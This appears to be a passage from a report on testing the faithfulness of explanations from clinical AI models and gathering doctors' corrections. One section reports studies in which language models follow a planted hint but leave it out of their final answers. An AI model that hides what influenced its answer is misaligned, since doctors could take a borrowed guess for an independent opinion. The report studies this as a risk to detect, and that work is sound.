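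### Retraining without the top features

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the problem of strange images by training networks on them. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they explained every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10 percent of pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of pixels. Because training varies by chance, they trained five networks for each method at each level. If an explanation is good, removing its top-ranked pixels should make accuracy fall faster than removing random pixels does.

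Their results show that deleting pixels without retraining the network can be badly misleading. Their original network classified 76.68 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. When they removed a random 90 percent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar. Tests with retraining showed that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking at finding the pixels that mattered.

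That result counts strongly against three popular methods, but ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the team set out to explain. Suppose the hospital deletes the scanner column and retrains the readmission model. If patients with earlier admissions often have portable X-rays, the new model can give the earlier admission more points and predict almost as well, even though the original model adds 6 points for the scanner. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every copy of the same information is gone, which is why they test several levels of removal.

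Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another fault in ROAR, a bias towards blurry heatmaps. When they processed finished heatmaps without using the model or the data, the ROAR scores often improved, even though the changes could not have added any information about the model. ROAR suits researchers comparing methods better than a hospital checking one product, and a hospital without the training data can't run it at all.

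### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. In the weight test that Guided Backpropagation failed, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network one layer at a time, from the output to the input, and compared the heatmap with the original after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. If a heatmap of a CT scan looks the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be showing how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

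The team has to compare the numbers as well as the pictures, because an explanation can look much the same after its values have changed. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

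Later papers questioned some of the failures. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, such as the choice of task or removing signs before the comparison. A failure on one set of images is therefore a strong warning about using the method on similar images, but it doesn't show that the method fails everywhere.

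Passing the test proves even less. If the hospital replaced the points in the readmission formula with random numbers, software that always printed "earlier admission and poor kidney function" would rightly fail because its output wouldn't change, but software that listed the features in exactly the wrong order would pass because its list would change.

### Small changes to the input

Two nearly identical scans with the same output should have similar explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution across all inputs within a chosen small distance of the original. They also review attacks in which researchers drastically changed the heatmap by altering an image almost imperceptibly, while the prediction stayed nearly the same. In a hospital, an unstable heatmap could jump from one lung to the other when a technician crops the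 X-ray slightly differently.

Methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME, need a simpler check first. The team runs the software several times on the same case, and if the top features change, the sample is too small.

A stable explanation can still be wrong, as with the software that prints the same two reasons for everybody. A large change in the explanation isn't always a fault, either. Deleting B lowers the output by 22 points for our patient but would lower it by only 10 for a patient with no earlier admission, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that difference. The test is therefore most informative for changes that have no medical meaning and don't affect the output.

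### When methods disagree

Checking whether explanation methods agree is an appealing test because it needs no deletions or retraining. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists cared whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same signs, but they didn't expect the numbers to match.

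Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a feature only if it also has the same position in both lists. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image) had a correlation of 0.001 when ranking individual pixels.

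People had no good way to settle these disagreements. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey offer a better procedure for comparing two explanation methods. They first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that both use the same baseline and treat missing features the same way, and finally that neither has a large sampling error. A disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks.

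Many explanations change when the baseline does. For example, a patient with an earlier admission, healthy kidneys and an ordinary X-ray scores 30. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values for these three features are 20, 0 and 0. With the average patient as the baseline, they are 11.5, −9.5 and −3. The healthy kidneys contribute nothing under the first baseline, but under the second they are the main reason the score isn't higher. Both explanations are correct, because the first compares this patient with the healthiest kind and the second with a typical one.

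Innani and colleagues treat disagreement between methods as a sign that either one method has produced an artefact or the model's reasoning is ambiguous, and that a pathologist should look. This is sensible once the team has ruled out different settings as the cause, since otherwise pathologists would be investigating differences in software.

### Checking the tests themselves

Faithfulness tests can disagree as much as explanations do. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one test ranked highest often came last in another. These disagreements are hard to settle because nobody knows the right explanation for a real network.

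A team can get round this by planting a known shortcut in the training data. Bastings and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to text, checked that the trained model used them, and then tested whether explanation methods ranked them near the top. A radiology team could do the same by printing a small mark on most of the pneumonia X-rays in a copy of its training data. If the network comes to depend on the mark and the heatmap doesn't show it, the method has failed on a case with a known answer. But the result applies only to shortcuts of that kind. A method that finds a small printed mark might still miss a difference in contrast across the whole image.

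### How much correctness matters to people

All these tests assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026) with 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw wavy lines that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained a planted peak or valley, hidden among random ones of similar size, and a heatmap showed which part of the line had decided the class. There was no real AI system, so the researchers knew exactly what the right explanation was.

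They divided the participants into four groups of about 50 and shifted the heatmaps sideways to cover 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the planted feature. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the system's answer for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average test accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
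|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 69.0 percent | 14 of 51 |
| 85 percent | 62.5 percent | 17 of 51 |
| 70 percent | 54.4 percent | 4 of 50 |
| 55 percent | 52.5 percent | 2 of 48 |

During practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance, which it did by the seventh line. In the final test, the groups at 70 and 55 percent correctness performed about equally badly, and both did significantly worse than the fully correct group. The difference between the 85 and 100 percent groups was inconclusive. Lower correctness mostly reduced how many people worked out the system at all. Nobody in the bottom two groups scored above 75 percent. Even with fully correct heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance.

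The participants' ratings were a poor guide. In the 70 percent group, 40 percent said they understood how the system worked, compared with 59 percent of those with perfect heatmaps. This is a good reason not to use expert satisfaction as a test of faithfulness, though the participants weren't experts and the task deliberately made prior knowledge useless. A radiologist might notice that a heatmap had missed a tumour, or might equally read meaning into whatever area it highlighted.

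A team also cannot use the result as a pass mark, because the 85 percent describes how much of a known region the heatmap covered, which deletion curves do not measure. The experiment does suggest that a moderately wrong heatmap can be nearly useless to people who have no other information.

### Reasons that language models write

Written reasons need different tests because they don't come with a ranking of features. Bolla and colleagues deleted the clinical concepts that a model cited. In another common test, the researcher records the model's answer, asks again with a hint that points to a different one, and keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint evidently influenced those answers, so the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

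Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. Young then gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9 percent when the hint was a user's suggested answer.

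A keyword search also found acknowledgments of the influence in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. A doctor who sees only the final answer would therefore usually miss the influence, even when the model had mentioned it in its notes.

These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly, so the test is better at detecting omitted influences than invented ones. A model might also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

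Omission is still serious in a hospital. A referral letter often contains the referring doctor's guess, which works much like a hint. If the model adopts the guess but justifies it entirely from the scan, the radiologist will think two independent opinions agree. A hospital can test for this by adding a wrong guess to cases with known answers. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, since rates vary so much between models.

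### A minimum set of tests

Sarpong and Commey's checklist asks for at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with any known weaknesses of the method. A hospital also needs to check for omissions, compare a second method and test any written reasons:

| Test | What to do | When to hold the explanation back |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Randomise the weights or shuffle the training labels, and compare the attributions with their signs | The explanation hardly changes |
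| Deletion | Delete the top features, then the same number at random, using two realistic replacements | The top features don't matter more than random ones under both |
| Omission | Keep only the features shown and delete the rest | The output changes enough to affect a decision |
| Stability | Repeat with new random samples, then with trivial changes to the input | The top features or their signs change while the output doesn't |
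| Second method | Use a different mechanism with the same output, features and baseline | The top features differ and nobody can explain why |
| Written reasons, if any | Delete each cited reason, then add a misleading hint | The output and its probability don't move, or the model follows the hint without saying so |

The team should set its limits before seeing the results, and it should test on cases from every hospital and scanner the product will serve. Innani and colleagues found that few pathology studies check whether explanations hold up across sites. A hospital that has bought a closed product can't randomise the model's weights, so it should ask the vendor for the result of that test.

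How much an explanation can leave out depends on the decision it is used for. The scanner's 6 points affect the telephone list at a threshold of 35 but not at 40. The discharging doctor uses the score itself, so the flattering note fails. A display passes if it lists all four terms of the readmission formula and the 10 points every patient starts with, because anyone can add them up and get 58. Clinicians who see that display will object to the scanner, and this time they will be objecting to something the model does.

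## Collecting corrections from domain experts

A doctor who sees 6 points for the portable scanner may well say "that's ridiculous", but a developer can't do much with that. The doctor might mean that the scanner has no effect on the patient, that 6 points is too many, that staff used a different scanner, or that doctors don't need to see this line. Each complaint needs a different fix, so the team has to collect feedback in a way that lets them distinguish between these complaints.

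### Forms of feedback

Ratings are the quickest kind of feedback to collect. Ketabi and colleagues describe a study in which six neurosurgeons rated 16 heatmap methods by how well the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. These scores can rank methods by plausibility, but they don't measure faithfulness, and a developer can't tell from "2 out of 5" what to change.

Marking an explanation item by item gives the developer more information. For each feature, the expert says whether it should count, whether it pushes the output in the right direction, and whether its share is too small, about right or too large. A doctor could agree that poor kidney function raises the risk but object to the 12 extra points added when the patient has also had an earlier admission. The form therefore needs a line for each combination of features the explanation scores, as it would for the insulin-dosing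 model in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, whose explanations score interactions between features.

For images, the expert can redraw the highlighted region. This takes more effort, and the outline can be as ambiguous as the heatmap it corrects. For example, a radiologist who outlines a tumour hasn't specified whether the model should use the tumour's edge, brightness or texture.

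Experts can also choose the better of two explanations. This way, they don't have to agree on what a rating of 4 means, but the developer learns only which explanation they preferred.

A rule such as "never count the type of scanner" covers every patient at once. However, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that rules from different experts can conflict, and that experts find it hard to attach probabilities to them. A counterexample is a case that shows where the model's reasoning fails, such as a fit patient who was X-rayed with the portable scanner only because the ordinary one was broken.

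Free-text comments capture things that the form's designers didn't think to offer as options. For example, a doctor who writes "we use the portable one for people too ill to move" has explained why the scanner predicts readmission and pointed the developer to a better feature, a direct measure of how ill the patient is. But somebody has to read and interpret the comments. As a compromise, Ketabi and colleagues used a questionnaire with 28 multiple-choice questions, 11 of which had an "other" option, and two free-text questions. It took about 20 minutes to complete.

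Teso and colleagues matched types of feedback to the ways developers had used them. The table below simplifies their map and adds examples from the readmission model:

| Feedback | A doctor's correction | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| New value for a parameter | "An earlier admission should be worth 15 points" | Change the parameter |
| Corrected attribution, as a marked list or a redrawn region | "The scanner shouldn't count" | Add altered training cases, penalise the model during training for using the feature, or block the feature |
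| Edited or added rule | "Call anyone with an earlier admission who lives alone" | Generate training cases that follow the rule, or apply the rule to the model's output |
| Counterexample | The fit patient and the broken scanner | Add the case to the training data |
| Description of what separates two groups | "Unstable patients need oxygen or a monitor" | Turn the description into rules and add classifiers that use them |

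The same correction can lead to different repairs. When an expert strikes out a feature, CAIPI adds copies of the case with that feature randomised to the training data, while other methods change the training objective. The map doesn't include overall ratings or choices between two explanations, which fits how little information they give about what to change.

### EluciDebug

In 2010, Kulesza and colleagues proposed explanatory debugging, the idea behind much of this work. The system explains its prediction, and the user corrects it by editing the explanation. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents a working version, EluciDebug, which looked like an email program and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball.

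EluciDebug used naive Bayes, a simple method that scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of all messages by the probability of each word in the message. It estimated those probabilities as follows:

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's messages. p is the number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1, which stops an unseen word from getting a probability of zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Users saw a bar for each word in each folder and could drag it up to raise p.

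Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and "goalie" appears once. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40), or 0.04. A user who thinks the word matters more drags its bar until p, the amount added to the word's count, rises from 1 to 6. This raises the probability to 7/55, or about 0.13. If the folder later grows tenfold, "goalie" appears 10 times out of 400. Its probability is then 16/415, or about 0.04, compared with 0.03 without the correction, so the correction has little effect. EluciDebug prevented this by increasing the values of p in proportion to the counts, which keeps the probability at 0.13.

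Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Everyone started with 10 labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The 40 people with the full program could edit words as well as label messages. The other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations.

The editors added 34.5 words on average, removed 8.2 and labelled 47 messages, while the control group labelled 182. The editors' classifiers scored 0.85 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.77 for the control group. That comparison favoured the editors, because the control group's classifiers could use only ten words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained both sets of classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, the control group's scored 0.94 and the editors' 0.87. But the control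 group had needed almost four times as many labels, and it was never ahead after the same number of actions. Correcting features therefore suits experts with little time or few cases, while labelling works better when labels are easy to obtain.

The editors also scored 52 percent higher than the control group on a test of how the classifier worked (15.8 against 10.4 out of 24). Most of the gain came from words that the classifier used even though they had no obvious link to a topic. However, only the editors could see an explanation of the test classifier's words during the test, so the result is better evidence that people can read such an explanation than that they had learned how the system worked. Neither group understood the effect of folder size well.

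Kulesza and colleagues based the program on two sets of principles. Explanations should be sound (close to what this report calls faithful) and complete, but not overwhelming. Corrections should be actionable (users can make them in the explanation itself) and reversible, so EluciDebug had unlimited undo. The system should always honour feedback, because people stop making corrections if their corrections seem to have no effect. It should also show the effect of each change, however small. EluciDebug did this with arrows beside the numbers that had changed.

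Honouring feedback is harder in a hospital than in a personal inbox. The owner of an inbox is the final authority on what belongs in each folder, and a bad correction harms only that person, whereas a doctor who corrects a shared model changes the scores of other doctors' patients. The hospital can still honour the correction by recording it, testing it and telling the doctor what happened, without applying it straight away.

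Healthcare workers can make useful corrections if the tools are simple. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 of them ten minutes to improve the training data of a diabetes model. Half chose which features to keep and set limits on their values, and the other half approved automatic corrections. In the manual group, 84 percent made the model more accurate than the default, compared with 67 percent in the automated group. Participants could retrain the model as often as they liked, and repeated attempts can produce some improvement by luck, so a hospital should check the result on data not used for tuning.

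### Setting up a round of feedback

Before designing a form, the team should find out what experts want to ask. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows developers who were building a system to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The developers deliberately showed clinicians predictions with no explanation and noted their questions. The clinicians wanted something they could compare with their own assessment, whereas the developers had assumed they wanted to know about the system's inner workings.

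The choice of cases matters as much as the form. Teso and colleagues warn that even faithful explanations can make a model look better than it is if they cover only some kinds of case. A random sample shows what is typical but may miss rare faults, so the team should add cases where the model was wrong and cases where two versions of the explanation differ. For the readmission model, the sample should include all eight kinds of patient. A doctor who saw only patients with all three features might not consider what the scanner adds for someone who is otherwise healthy. The team should analyse the random cases separately, because the added cases will make faults look more common than they are.

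Experts should write down their own reasons before they see the model's, so that the team gets an opinion the model hasn't influenced. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians read ten randomly selected reports of patients with seizures or blackouts, and explained their diagnosis of each before rating three explanations from the system. This method is slow, since the ten cases took about an hour and a half.

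If the team is comparing an old version with a new one, the experts shouldn't know which is which. Both should have the same layout and appear in random order. Each expert should score alone before any discussion, because a junior doctor may otherwise defer to a senior one. Discussion is still useful afterwards, provided the team keeps the original scores. The clinicians in the cerebral palsy project disagreed about one infant but agreed after a third replay. Averaging their opinions wouldn't have shown that they needed another look at the evidence.

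The final check needs new cases and experts who did not work on the revision. A revised explanation may fit the cases used to revise it but fail on others. Experts who asked the team to remove the scanner from the explanation will also recognise the version without it, even if the labels are hidden, and may approve of it because the change was their idea.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the hospital builds a larger readmission model with ten features, and three doctors independently mark each feature "keep" or "strike". Each feature gives three pairs of doctors to compare:

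| Marks | Number of features | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three keep | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Three strike | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Two keep, one strike | 2 | 2 of 6 |
| One keep, two strike | 2 | 2 of 6 |

The doctors agree in 22 of 30 pairs, or 73 percent. Some of that would happen by chance. Half of all the marks are "keep", so two doctors marking at random in those proportions would agree 0.5² + 0.5² = 50 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the doctors achieved:

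κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

If the doctors instead unanimously keep six features and vote two to one to keep the other four, they still agree in 22 of 30 pairs. But 26 of the 30 marks are now "keep", so chance agreement rises to 77 percent and kappa falls from a moderate value to −0.15, which means agreement is worse than chance.

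In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians rated labels that language models had assigned to health questions. They gave identical scores 83 to 87 percent of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because nearly all the scores were high. A team should therefore report raw agreement, kappa and how often raters used each answer.

Raters may also use the same scale differently. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four clinicians each compared 50 pairs of explanations. On the quality of the medical concepts, all four chose the same method more often than its rival, yet their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.04. On faithfulness, kappa was −0.06, and one clinician declared a tie in 45 pairs while another declared none. The clinicians could look at the patient's data, but that doesn't show what the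 model did with it, so they had little basis for judging faithfulness.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the raters. If one rater's scores have an ICC of r, the average of k raters has an ICC of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.272 for single clinicians rating diabetes advice and 0.529 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, reaching 0.8, a common target, would take 11 clinicians. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), pathologists rating explanatory text had a single-rater ICC of at most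 0.138. At that level, reaching 0.8 would take about 25 pathologists.

Few hospitals can find 25 pathologists, so it is usually better to ask a more specific question. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated AI triage tools on a six-point scale. They gave the same score 90 percent of the time for medical jargon, but only 25 percent of the time for the accuracy of the diagnosis. Overall, they matched exactly in 48.7 percent of ratings and came within one point in 88.8 percent. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because raters who mostly use two neighbouring scores will nearly always be within a point of each other.

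### Prostate cancer specialists and 216 patients

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) collected feedback on both general patterns and single patients for the same task, predicting whether someone would be alive ten years after prostate cancer treatment.

The team first asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if nothing else changed. It looked for features where a majority agreed on the direction of the effect, and discussed them with its main clinical collaborator. An increase in any of nine features, including age, tumour stage and the level of PSA (a protein in the blood that often rises with prostate cancer), should only ever lower the chance of survival.

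An ordinary model trained on 68,345 patients broke this rule, because its predicted survival rose and fell as PSA increased. The team then trained a constrained model, in which predicted survival could only fall as any of the nine features increased. Both models scored 0.77 for ranking patients, where 0.5 is chance. When the team forced the nine features in the opposite direction, performance dropped at every training set size, so not every rule would have fit the data equally well.

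Next, the team tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations of single patients. It trained pairs of constrained and unconstrained models on 400 patients each, a size at which the two predicted about equally well but behaved differently. It chose nine pairs with unusually large differences in SHAP values and 24 patients for each pair, half from those with large differences. Six clinicians watched a ten-minute video about SHAP plots, answered ten comprehension questions, and judged 36 patients each. For every patient, they saw two plots of the five most important features, placed left and right at random, and chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

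Clinicians chose the constrained model for 47.7 percent of patients (95 percent confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2), which is no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose. But they chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations differed more. Each extra unit of SHAP distance (the sum of the differences between the two models' SHAP values) multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). For example, a one-unit increase in distance would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing it to 57 percent.

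Vallon and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tell such models apart when they differ enough, and that developers might train risk models on clinicians' preferences, much as they train chatbots on human preferences. This seems too optimistic. If clinicians had guessed when the plots were similar and recognised the better model when the plots differed, they would have chosen that model more than half the time overall. Either they favoured the unconstrained model when the plots were similar, or 216 choices were too few to show the pattern clearly. Only one clinician judged the plots for each patient, so nobody knows whether a second would have chosen the same plot.

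The task may have been the wrong way to find this fault. A model that wrongly predicts better survival at a PSA of 12 than at 10 has a bump in its curve, which a clinician can see only by comparing patients. A plot for one patient might show that a PSA of 12 lowered the chance of survival, which looks reasonable under both models. The survey questions covered the whole curve and produced nine constraints from five people, while the 216 comparisons produced none.

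Teams should therefore use curves or direct questions to ask experts about general patterns, and use single cases only for faults that are visible in one case, such as a heatmap on the wrong lung. If they compare versions on single patients, they should pick the patients for whom the versions differ most and report that they chose them this way.

### What healthcare studies measure

Researchers seldom use experts' reactions to improve a model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies of working systems and found only three that used explanations to improve the model. All three came from one line of research, in which physical therapists gave feedback on features in a system that assessed rehabilitation exercises.

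| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | About 30 |
| Whether the explanation contained what users expected | 25 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Whether the explanation was accurate as medicine | 11 |
| Whether users felt they could control or correct the system | 4 |
| Willingness to hand decisions to the system | 2 |
| Whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning | 1 |

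The last row partly reflects how Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues chose the studies, since researchers can test faithfulness without users and may have reported it elsewhere. Even so, most of these studies can't show whether people trusted or understood a true account of the model. Many measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood, and just two used questionnaires to find out how users thought the system worked. Researchers measured control for only two of the 18 systems with interactive parts.

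The separate rows for expected and medically accurate content are useful to anyone designing a form, because an explanation can label the anatomy in an X-ray correctly and still give a reason the radiologist didn't expect. If the team asks only whether the explanation "makes sense", it can't tell whether a "no" means the explanation was wrong or just unexpected.

Many of the studies were also small. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend detailed interviews when experts are that scarce. A small group can find faults, since the team needs only one doctor to explain what the portable scanner is for, but it can't show that a revised explanation is better than the old one.

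### When the correction is wrong

Experts tend to approve of explanations that match what they already believe. A team can check for this by mixing in a few explanations that it knows are unfaithful but agreeable, such as the note that leaves out the scanner. If the doctors prefer these, their scores measure plausibility, and the team shouldn't use those scores to choose between methods.

To detect fatigue, the team can show experts a few early cases again near the end of the session and compare the answers. If the answers differ much, the session was too long or the question was too vague. Varying the order between experts keeps the same cases from always coming last. Redrawing regions is especially tiring, so it makes sense to ask for it only when "wrong area" wouldn't give the developer enough information.

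The hardest mistake to catch is when an expert rejects a pattern that is true but unfamiliar. Models can find patterns that doctors don't know about, and these will be lost if the form's only options are "keep" and "strike". On a better form, experts answer separately whether they expected the feature, whether they can think of a reason for it, and whether it should affect the decision. An unexpected feature with no known reason goes on a list for investigation, which starts with checking whether the pattern also appears in another hospital's data.

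Accuracy alone can't settle these cases. In the prostate study, forcing the model to contradict the clinicians' knowledge made it less accurate, which suggests that the clinicians were right. But forcing the pneumonia model to treat asthma as a danger would probably also have made it less accurate on its own records, even though that correction was right. The team could confirm the correction only by finding out how hospitals had treated the patients.

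## Revising the explanation and leaving the model unchanged

Suppose the doctors agree that the portable scanner shouldn't count. The hospital can change the model or only the explanation, which is usually much quicker. To change the explanation, it can alter the presentation, such as the wording and layout, or the way its software computes the numbers. Doctors may welcome either change, but only changing the computation can replace a correct number with a wrong one.

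### Redesigning the presentation

In *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support* (2023), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues took an explanation through one cycle of prototype, test and redesign. Their method, Doctor XAI, explains the predictions of a model that reads a patient's history as a series of hospital visits, each with a list of diagnosis codes. The researchers developed the method without healthcare providers because they considered that work too technical. They then translated its rules into ordinary sentences, built a screen to display them and tested it online with healthcare providers. The researchers used the feedback to redesign the screen, partly through progressive disclosure, which shows a short version first and more detail on request.

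Explanations increased participants' trust in the system. However, Panigutti and colleagues designed the experiment to measure trust in correct suggestions, so it can't show whether the screen would also make people trust wrong ones. They cite earlier studies in which explanations increased overreliance.

Progressive disclosure would suit the readmission display if the first screen kept any line that could change the reader's decision or that has no medical basis. If it showed only the largest contributions, readers would have to click to see the scanner's contribution.

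Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose a bigger change. They interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. They concluded that practitioners need to know why a recommendation makes sense for a particular patient, and that generative AI could explain this in a conversation. A list such as "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08" doesn't explain it. Where appropriate, they would prioritize "contextual plausibility" over full detail about the algorithm.

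A nurse may well prefer that kind of explanation, but it is a clinical argument for the recommendation rather than an account of how the model produced it. A language model could write an equally good argument for telephoning a patient who is on the list only because of the scanner. Meske and colleagues recognise that designers face the problem of keeping such explanations faithful. They illustrate their ideas with mock-ups of screens, and a hospital that builds such a screen should label the text as a clinical rationale and show the model's own contributions separately.

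### Letting users limit the answer

Some tools let users revise an explanation by adding conditions to it. In REASONX, the counterfactual program by State and colleagues, the user can add conditions such as "age can only increase", which accumulate until the user withdraws them. Developers use REASONX by typing commands in Python, so a doctor would need a developer's help or a simpler interface.

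If the doctor rules out changing the earlier admission, the patient who scored 58 could come off the telephone list only by having healthy kidneys. If the doctor then adds that the kidney disease is permanent, no change would take the patient off the list. REASONX returns "No answer" in such a case, and the doctor can withdraw the second condition to get the earlier result back.

REASONX also measures the fidelity of its revised answers. It reasons over a decision tree, which may be a surrogate for a neural network or another black box. By default, it draws 10,000 cases that fit the answer and reports how often the black box gives the output the tree predicts. Adding a condition narrows the set of cases, so REASONX has to estimate fidelity again, and it reports "not available" when it can't. The sampling ignores correlations between features, so the figure may differ for real patients. Even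 so, estimating fidelity again after every revision is good practice for any such tool.

A softer approach is to prefer some answers without forbidding the rest. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, do this by adding a penalty to the search for a counterfactual. Their method looks for the case e that changes the model's decision and minimises

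cost = ‖x − e‖² + λ ‖x − e‖² (unfamiliar features only)

where x is the original case. The first term is the total size of the change, and the second counts changes to features the user doesn't know about. Raising λ pushes the search towards familiar features. For example, a patient at risk of diabetes might learn that running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kilograms would lower the predicted risk, instead of receiving a target for blood sugar.

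On a breast cancer dataset, favoring changes to familiar features raised the average squared change from 8.82 to 10.74 but cut the part that fell on unfamiliar features from 7.27 to 1.25. When Jeyasothy and colleagues forbade changes to unfamiliar features altogether, the average rose to 22.42, and the search found no answer for 11 percent of the cases. They used a shallow decision tree to decide which features counted as familiar and did not test the results on people.

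However strict the condition, these counterfactuals are all true of the model, because the search accepts only cases that change its decision. They just don't show the smallest change that would do so. The same framework is riskier with surrogates, where the first term measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model. The penalty then makes the software choose a less accurate surrogate because it uses more familiar features. If the hospital fitted a surrogate that avoided features doctors don't expect, the scanner would be the first feature left out.

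Medical knowledge can also inform an explanation without changing the model's answers. Doctor XAI uses a standard hierarchy of diagnoses to create medically plausible variations of patient records. The hierarchy determines which cases the researchers test, but the model still produces every output.

### Scoring pairs of features

The most detailed example of experts revising a computation comes from a hospital in Shanghai, where researchers explained a model that recommends insulin doses. To show how features act together, they used the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, introduced by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*.

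Ordinary Shapley values split the readmission patient's 12 shared points between the earlier admission (A) and poor kidney function (B). The Shapley-Taylor index, when computed for single features and pairs, lists those points separately under the pair A and B.

Each feature first gets the points it adds to a patient who has none of the others. That is 30 − 10 = 20 for A, 20 − 10 = 10 for B and 16 − 10 = 6 for the portable scanner (C). The score for a pair is the extra effect of having both features:

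δ(A,B) = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

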